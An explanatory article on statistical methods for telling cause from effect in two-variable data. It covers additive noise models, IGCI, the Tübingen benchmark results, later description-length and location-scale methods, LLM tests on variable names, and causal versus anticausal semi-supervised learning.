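Not all causal mechanisms have additive noise, though the method may seem to assume that they do. Janzing himself says in his 2015 talk that the method "seems quite ad hoc" without a deeper foundation. Janzing and Steudel (2009) try to supply one in *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory*.

If Y were really the cause, through some mechanism without additive noise, the data could still fit an additive noise model from X to Y, but only if P(Y) matched P(X | Y) very closely. Given P(X | Y) and the slope of f at a single point, one can calculate the second derivative of log p(y) everywhere. The slope of log p(y) at one point then determines the whole of P(Y). P(Y) and P(X | Y) would therefore share all the information in P(Y) except what it takes to specify two points and two slopes. This would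 violate the algorithmic independence of mechanisms.

The argument is strong only if P(Y) is complex. Describing a Gaussian takes just two numbers, its mean and standard deviation, with or without the help of P(X | Y). Since P(X | Y) doesn't shorten the description, there is no evidence against Y as the cause, which agrees with the ambiguity of the linear Gaussian case.

Janzing and Steudel extend the result to finite-valued variables that almost fit an additive noise model. But their argument gives no reason to prefer the better of two poor fits, so it supports the original procedure more than one that always chooses the direction with the better fit.

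### IGCI: inferring direction without noise

If Y is an exact, invertible function of X, there are no residuals to test, and an additive noise model with zero noise fits in both directions. Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues developed IGCI for this case in *Inferring deterministic causal relations* (2010), relying directly on the ICM principle.

In the simplest version, we rescale both variables to run from 0 to 1 and suppose that f rises from f(0) = 0 to f(1) = 1. If X is the cause, its density p(x) should be uncorrelated with the logarithm of the slope f′(x):

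∫ p(x) log f′(x) dx = ∫ log f′(x) dx

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The left side is the average log-slope at the places where the data lie, and the right side is the average over the whole interval. They are equal if the data do not gather where the curve is especially steep or flat. In practice one expects only approximate equality. Daniušis and colleagues call the justification of this condition "the most delicate part of our theory".

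The condition then fails in the other direction. The density of Y at y = f(x) is p(x)/f′(x), because a flat part of the curve maps many values of X into a narrow range of Y. So Y is concentrated where f is flat, which is also where the inverse function is steep. If Y were the cause, its density would be correlated with the slope of the function that turns Y into X.

The score for X → Y is the left side of the equation, ∫ p(x) log f′(x) dx. The slope f′ averages 1 over the interval. Since the logarithm is concave, the average of log f′ is at most log 1 = 0, and it is 0 only if f is a straight line. If the condition holds, the score is therefore negative whenever f is nonlinear. The score for Y → X is the same number with the opposite sign. We infer that X is the cause if the score for X → Y is negative, and that Y is the cause if it is positive.

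For example, let X be uniform on [0, 1] and Y = X². The slope is 2x, so the score is

∫ log(2x) dx = log 2 − 1 ≈ −0.31

and we correctly infer that X is the cause. The density of X is constant, so its covariance with the log-slope is exactly 0. The density of Y is 1/(2√y), which is high near 0, where squaring is flat. The inverse function √y has exactly the same expression as its slope, and the covariance in this direction is ½.

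The score also equals the entropy of Y minus the entropy of X, where entropy measures how evenly a variable spreads over its range, so the rule selects the less evenly spread variable as the effect. The method's name comes from a related equation, in which the unevenness of Y equals the unevenness of X plus a contribution from the function, much as squared lengths add in a right-angled triangle. In the example, X is perfectly evenly spread, so all of Y's unevenness comes from the function.

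### When IGCI gets the direction wrong

Suppose instead that Y is the cause, with density 1/(2√y), and that X = √Y. Then X is uniform and the joint distribution is the same as before, so no calculation on the data can tell the two cases apart. The score is still −0.31, and we wrongly infer that X is the cause.

Such a match could be deliberate, as with the planner who chose sites for towns to get evenly spaced temperatures, or it could be an accident. Many quantities have mostly small values and a few large ones, so a mechanism that happens to be steepest for small values would mislead us.

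Daniušis and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with 1,000 samples and 100 repeats per setting. When X was densest near 0, the method was wrong every time if f was a square root or cube root, which are steepest there, but right every time if f(x) was x² or x³. For more irregular functions, made by adding five S-shaped curves with random parameters, it was right in 85% to 100% of noise-free trials, depending on the distribution of X. If a function has many steep and flat parts, the data are less likely to gather in all the steep ones by accident.

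Janzing, Steudel and colleagues (2014) make this intuition more precise in *Justifying Information-Geometric Causal Inference*. Because the slope averages 1, it can be far above 1 on only a small part of the interval, but far below 1 on most of it. It is therefore more suspicious to find many points on steep parts than on flat ones. In the example of X², 20 points would give a total score of about 6.1 for Y → X. If we had picked the 20 values of Y evenly at random, the chance of a total that high would be at most e^(−6.1), or about 1 in 460.

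This calculation treats an even spread as the default distribution of a cause. Daniušis and colleagues also allow other reference distributions, such as a Gaussian, which requires rescaling each variable to variance 1 instead of to the range from 0 to 1. In the example, using a Gaussian changes the score only from −0.31 to −0.34. The two choices can give different causal directions, for instance because of outliers, though Daniušis and colleagues found this to be rare in their experiments. Mooij and colleagues compare choosing a reference distribution to choosing a kernel in machine learning, and say that the problem is not well-defined without this choice.

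To estimate the score from data, one can sort the points by X and average the logarithm of the slope between neighbours. Noise disrupts this estimate because, as the sample grows, neighbouring values of X get closer together while their values of Y still differ by the noise, so the estimated slopes grow without limit. The usual remedy is to calculate the score separately in each direction and choose the direction with the lower score. Daniušis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a small amount of noise does not change the inferred direction, but they warn that the method may fail completely when the noise is very large. Four years later, Janzing and colleagues still described attempts to extend the theory to noisy relations as "only preliminary".

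## How the methods and the principle fared on real data

By the mid-2010s researchers had proposed many ways to tell cause from effect, but nobody had compared them very systematically. Mooij and colleagues tested 37 variants of ANM and IGCI on a benchmark called CauseEffectPairs, and published the final version of their study in 2016. The benchmark, often called the Tübingen pairs, had grown from eight pairs in a 2008 competition to 100 pairs from 37 datasets in fields such as meteorology, medicine, engineering and economics. Mooij and colleagues used the 95 pairs in which each variable is a single number.

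### How the benchmark works

Each pair had to have at least a few hundred samples and a causal direction that was known or obvious from the meaning of the variables. An experiment would best establish the direction but was no longer possible for many pairs, so the researchers imagined one, such as lifting a thermometer with a balloon to see how altitude affects temperature. They also considered whether latitude could explain the data. Germany's mountains are in the south, so latitude alone should make high places warmer, but they are colder, which suggests that altitude has the stronger effect.

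Other pairs are more debatable. The benchmark treats the latitude of a country's capital as a cause of life expectancy, sunspots as a cause of global temperature, and Hang Seng Bank's stock returns as a cause of HSBC's. Mooij and colleagues accept that hidden common causes may contribute to the dependence in some pairs. The benchmark's website, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Database with cause-effect pairs*, warns that its stated directions are not guaranteed to be correct.

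Many pairs are also closely related. Seven of them link the age of abalone to a measure of size or weight, and a method that gets one right will probably get the others right too. The researchers therefore gave each of these pairs a weight of 1/7, so that every dataset counts about as much as one pair. By their count, the benchmark contains only 37 weighted pairs.

They also simulated four sets of 100 pairs, using random functions and noise distributions. The first was a default set, the second added a hidden common cause, the third had very little noise, and the fourth had a nearly Gaussian cause and nearly additive Gaussian noise. All four included measurement error in both variables.

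Finally, they made small changes to the real data that should not affect the inferred causal direction. In one version, they rounded the more finely recorded variable until it had as many distinct values as the other. In another, they filled the gaps between recorded values with random noise, and in a third, they added noise with a standard deviation of one billionth.

Each method received two scores. Accuracy is the weighted share of correct answers when the method must choose a direction for every pair. The area under the curve (AUC) also reflects confidence. It is the chance that the method favours X → Y more strongly for a random pair in which X is the cause than for one in which Y is. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A method with modest accuracy can still have a high AUC if its confidence is low for most of the pairs it gets wrong.

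### The results of the 2016 study

The original ANM method from 2008 had an accuracy of 63 ± 10% and an AUC of 0.74 ± 0.05 on the real pairs. A variant that compares entropies instead of testing independence with HSIC had a higher accuracy, 69 ± 10%, but a lower AUC, 0.68 ± 0.06. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The HSIC-based versions of ANM were 63% to 85% accurate across all the real and simulated data, and the small changes hardly affected their accuracy. This is better than one might expect, because the noise in the simulations was generally not additive. Versions that assumed Gaussian distributions did little better than chance on the real pairs.

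IGCI was much less reliable. On the simulated data, no version did well with a uniform reference distribution, and with a Gaussian one accuracy ranged from below chance on the default set to over 90% on the nearly Gaussian set. The researchers had expected IGCI to do best on the set with little noise, but it didn't, apparently because many of the functions were close to linear or not invertible.

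On the real pairs, the original versions of IGCI beat chance but fell short of the roughly 80% that Janzing and others had reported in 2012. Mooij and colleagues suggest that the larger benchmark and stricter weighting could explain the drop. With the uniform reference, adding noise of one billionth reduced these versions' accuracy to chance. One of the best versions on the real pairs only compared the ratio of each variable's standard deviation to its range. The researchers say the apparent success of some versions "remains somewhat of a mystery".

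Rounding explains part of the problem. IGCI's slope estimate is undefined if two neighbouring points have the same recorded value. Similarly, the entropy of a continuous variable becomes minus infinity if the variable takes only finitely many values. Some estimators discard repeated values, and one of these made ANM do worse than chance on the real pairs. Another returned minus infinity in both directions for most pairs, which gave no basis for choosing between them. HSIC doesn't have this problem, which helps explain why the oldest method was among the best.

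Rounding could also reveal which variable is the cause. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* notes that causes in the benchmark are more often discrete than effects. People often record age in whole years, for instance, but weight more finely. A method might therefore succeed by detecting differences in rounding.

### How much the study establishes

An accuracy of 63% on 37 weighted pairs has a standard error of about 8 points, so it is less than two standard errors above chance. Testing so many methods weakens the evidence further. If all 37 methods only guessed, we would still expect one or two to pass an ordinary 5% significance test. Mooij and colleagues calculate that, after correcting for the number of methods, an accuracy of 65% would need about 120 weighted pairs to be significant, roughly three times as many as they had.

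They conclude that the results provide "some evidence" that one can distinguish cause from effect in purely observational data, but that the methods must perform better before they are useful in practice. They also say collecting more validation data should take priority over inventing more methods. The benchmark has since grown only to 108 pairs, and *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* describes it as the only widely accepted collection of real pairs.

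The study's main theorem is that a version of ANM is consistent, meaning that the chance of a correct answer approaches 1 as the sample grows. The proof shows that the dependence created by errors in the fitted curve becomes negligible if those errors shrink to zero.

The theorem assumes that an additive noise model holds in exactly one direction. It doesn't prove that this direction is the causal one; the researchers call that "an empirical assumption". It also doesn't cover data that the model fits in neither direction, or establish how large a sample is needed. It applies to a slightly different method, which compares HSIC values using a kernel chosen in advance. The version that scored 63% compares p-values and adapts its kernel to the data.

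Prakash, Xia and Erosheva (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery*, review such guarantees and note that real data may often violate the assumptions behind them. They also cite work by Konstantin Genin and Conor Mayo-Wilson suggesting that a stronger guarantee, uniform consistency, may be impossible under common assumptions. No single sample size would then be large enough for every distribution the model allows. This is plausible for ANM, because a relation can be arbitrarily close to the ambiguous linear Gaussian case.

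Prakash and colleagues also criticise methods and software that always return a direction without a measure of uncertainty. They recommend testing each direction separately and accepting an inconclusive result if both pass or both fail, much as in the original 2008 procedure.

The study was also limited by its assumption that there were no hidden common causes. The HSIC-based methods still did reasonably well in simulations that included one, but X did cause Y in those simulations. The researchers don't claim that the methods can distinguish a causal relation from an association produced entirely by a common cause. In epidemiology and economics, that distinction is often more important than the direction of causation, because the possible direction is already known.

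### Later methods and their scores

One line of later work relaxes the assumption of additive noise. In a location-scale noise model, the cause can change both the average of the effect and the size of its scatter:

Y = f(X) + g(X)N, with g(X) > 0 and N independent of X

To test the direction X → Y, one subtracts the estimated average of Y at each value of X, divides by the estimated scatter, and checks whether the result is independent of X. This test would suit the abalone data.

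In *Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression*, Klippert, Huynh and Marx (2026) estimate both quantities with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on many tabular prediction tasks. Their method, LOSCAR, averaged 90% across 19 benchmarks, with perfect scores on several simulated ones. On the real pairs it scored 71.7%, while a version that allowed only additive noise scored 60.5%.

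The other main approach uses description length as a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* introduces one such method, RDMDL, and reruns 17 earlier ones. The table compares its accuracies on the real pairs with those Klippert and colleagues obtained.

| Method | Approach | Rate-Distortion MDL paper | Klippert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
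| ANM | additive noise | 60.4% | 60.5% (with TabPFN) |
| IGCI | shape of the distribution | 60.9% | not tested |
| LOCI | location-scale noise | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| ROCHE | location-scale noise | 53.0% | 77.3% |
| LOSCAR | location-scale noise | not tested | 71.7% |
| bQCD | description length | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| SLOPE | description length | 73.3% | not tested |
| RDMDL | description length | 71.9% | not tested |

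ROCHE's accuracy differs by 24 points between the two papers. Klippert and colleagues left out pairs with binary variables and rescaled the rest, but it is unclear whether such choices explain such a large gap. With so few independent pairs, the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) gives another example of how much implementation matters, with accuracies of 66.3% and 54.1% for two versions of its likelihood-ratio test.

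Methods that do well on simulated data don't reliably do well on the real pairs, or the reverse. LCUBE, another description-length method, was right every time on five simulated sets with additive, location-scale or multiplicative noise, but scored only 58.9% on the real pairs. SLOPE, the most accurate in the 2026 rerun, was right for only 7% of the simulated pairs with multiplicative noise. A score that far below 50% means the pattern SLOPE takes as a sign of the cause is, in those simulations, usually a sign of the effect. Klippert and colleagues also tested two neural networks that other researchers had trained on simulated causal data, which scored only 61% and 62% on the real pairs.

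Some high scores are also hard to interpret because the methods train on the benchmark itself. The Rate-Distortion MDL paper excludes one such method from its comparison and advises caution about the published results of two others.

The description-length methods are the most closely connected to the ICM principle, but their success is not clear evidence for it. In theory, they should compare the total length of describing the cause and the mechanism in each direction. The Rate-Distortion MDL paper finds that four earlier methods hardly use the description of the cause. Choosing the direction from the description of the supposed cause alone gave an AUC between 0.49 and 0.56, close to chance.

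RDMDL estimates this part more carefully, and the whole method achieves an AUC of 0.82. It still did well on pairs where both variables had many distinct values, so its success doesn't seem to depend only on rounding. The theory also predicts that when one part of the comparison favours the wrong direction, the other favours the right direction more strongly, but this effect didn't appear in the paper's results.

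### Do simulated benchmarks give away the answer?

Another explanation for near-perfect scores on simulated data may be that variance often reveals the causal order in simulations of larger graphs, as *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) shows. If X has variance 1, Y is X plus independent noise of variance 1, and Z is Y plus more such noise, then their variances are 1, 2 and 3, so sorting the variables by variance recovers the order. Reisach and colleagues found that a simple method based on such sorting could match leading algorithms on common simulated benchmarks. When they rescaled the variables to equal variance, the simple method and several of the leading algorithms did much worse.

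In real data, a variable's variance depends on the choice of units. Measuring altitude in metres instead of kilometres multiplies its variance by a million without changing what causes what. Mooij et al. and Klippert et al. rescaled every variable to variance 1, so differences in variance cannot explain their results.

Rescaling the variables doesn't remove every clue to their causal order in larger graphs. In 2023 Reisach and others showed that the share of a variable's variance explained by the other variables also tends to increase along that order. With only two variables and a linear fit, this share is the same in both directions.

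Ng, Huang and Zhang (2024) reply in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization* that sorting by variance isn't always why the leading algorithms succeed, and give counterexamples. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (Ormaniec, Sussex, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the simulation, rescaling each variable as it is generated, before it affects the next one. This removes the pattern in the variances and, in the paper's experiments, most of the pattern in the shares of variance explained.

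### Language models and variable names

In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues gave language models the names of the variables in each Tübingen pair but none of the measurements. GPT-4 chose the right causal direction for 97% of the pairs, far above any score in the table.

This is a different task from inferring the causal direction from measurements. The benchmark's creators chose pairs whose direction is obvious from the meaning of the variables, so a model that has learned about altitude and temperature from text can answer without any data. Kıcıman and colleagues also found that GPT-4 could reproduce parts of the benchmark from memory. The benchmark result shows that language models can supply useful background knowledge about causes.

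In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023), Schölkopf and others tried to stop language models from relying on background knowledge. They gave the models correlations and independences among variables with abstract names and asked whether a causal claim followed. The 17 models did little better than chance. Further training helped, but much of the improvement disappeared when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions. Current models are much stronger and may do better.

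### Predicting causes and predicting effects

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) also used the ICM principle to derive a prediction that doesn't involve discovering the causal direction. The prediction is about semi-supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns to predict Y from X using a few labelled examples, where both are known, and many unlabelled ones, where only X is known.

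Unlabelled examples provide information about P(X), but the algorithm has to estimate P(Y | X). If X causes Y, these are independent mechanisms, so P(X) should not help. In anticausal prediction, where Y causes X, P(X) depends on both P(Y) and the mechanism P(X | Y), so it may contain information about P(Y | X).

The earlier example of a switch that sets a voltage shows how this can work. Suppose we want to predict the position of the switch from the voltage. Without labels, we can see that the voltages cluster around 7 and 13, which suggests a boundary near 10. A single labelled example from each cluster may then be enough. Now suppose we want to predict whether the voltage will blow a fuse. The two clusters don't indicate the fuse's limit. If the limit is 12, a boundary near 10 would be wrong.

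To test the prediction, the researchers classified datasets from published comparisons by their causal direction. Recognising handwritten digits is anticausal, for example, because the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the shape on the page. One comparison covered eight standard benchmarks, and another covered 26 datasets and six types of classifier. The second used self-training, in which a classifier learns from labels it has assigned to new examples itself. Self-training generally didn't help on the causal datasets, but it reduced errors on several datasets that were anticausal or whose inputs and labels had a common cause.

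This agrees with the prediction, but the evidence is limited. Few of the datasets were causal, the researchers had to judge the causal direction themselves, and self-training also failed to help on many anticausal datasets. That failure doesn't contradict the principle, which implies only that unlabelled data can help on anticausal datasets.

In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021), Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, including Schölkopf, ran a larger test by reviewing over 100 published results on semi-supervised learning for language tasks. Unlabelled data improved performance by an average of about 1.7 percentage points on anticausal tasks and by almost nothing on causal ones, though results varied widely within each group.

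Janzing and Schölkopf also proved a version of the prediction in *Semi-Supervised Interpolation in an Anticausal Learning Scenario* (2015). For an increasing function without noise, they showed that unlabelled data help if and only if a condition similar to IGCI's independence assumption fails. They expect this condition to fail only in the anticausal direction.

Even when the principle holds, unlabelled data can reduce the average error of causal prediction without revealing anything about P(Y | X), as Peters and colleagues point out in their textbook. For example, if we fit a straight line to a curved relation, the best line depends on where most future inputs will lie, which we can estimate from unlabelled data. Many real tasks also mix the two directions. A doctor may predict a disease from both its causes, such as smoking, and its effects, such as a cough. Von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues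 (2020) study this case in *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality, and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* and propose looking for clusters in the effects after taking the causes into account.

The 2012 paper also considers the case where X causes Y and only P(X) changes. P(Y | X) then stays the same, so one might expect predictions based on causes to transfer well to new settings. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, using 16 tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. In every task, models that used all available variables were more accurate than models that used only causes, both in the original setting and in the new one. The mechanisms may have changed too, or the datasets may have lacked important causes. Even with a stable mechanism, a model that uses only causes can be less accurate than one that also uses effects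 of Y, if the relation between Y and those effects changes only a little.
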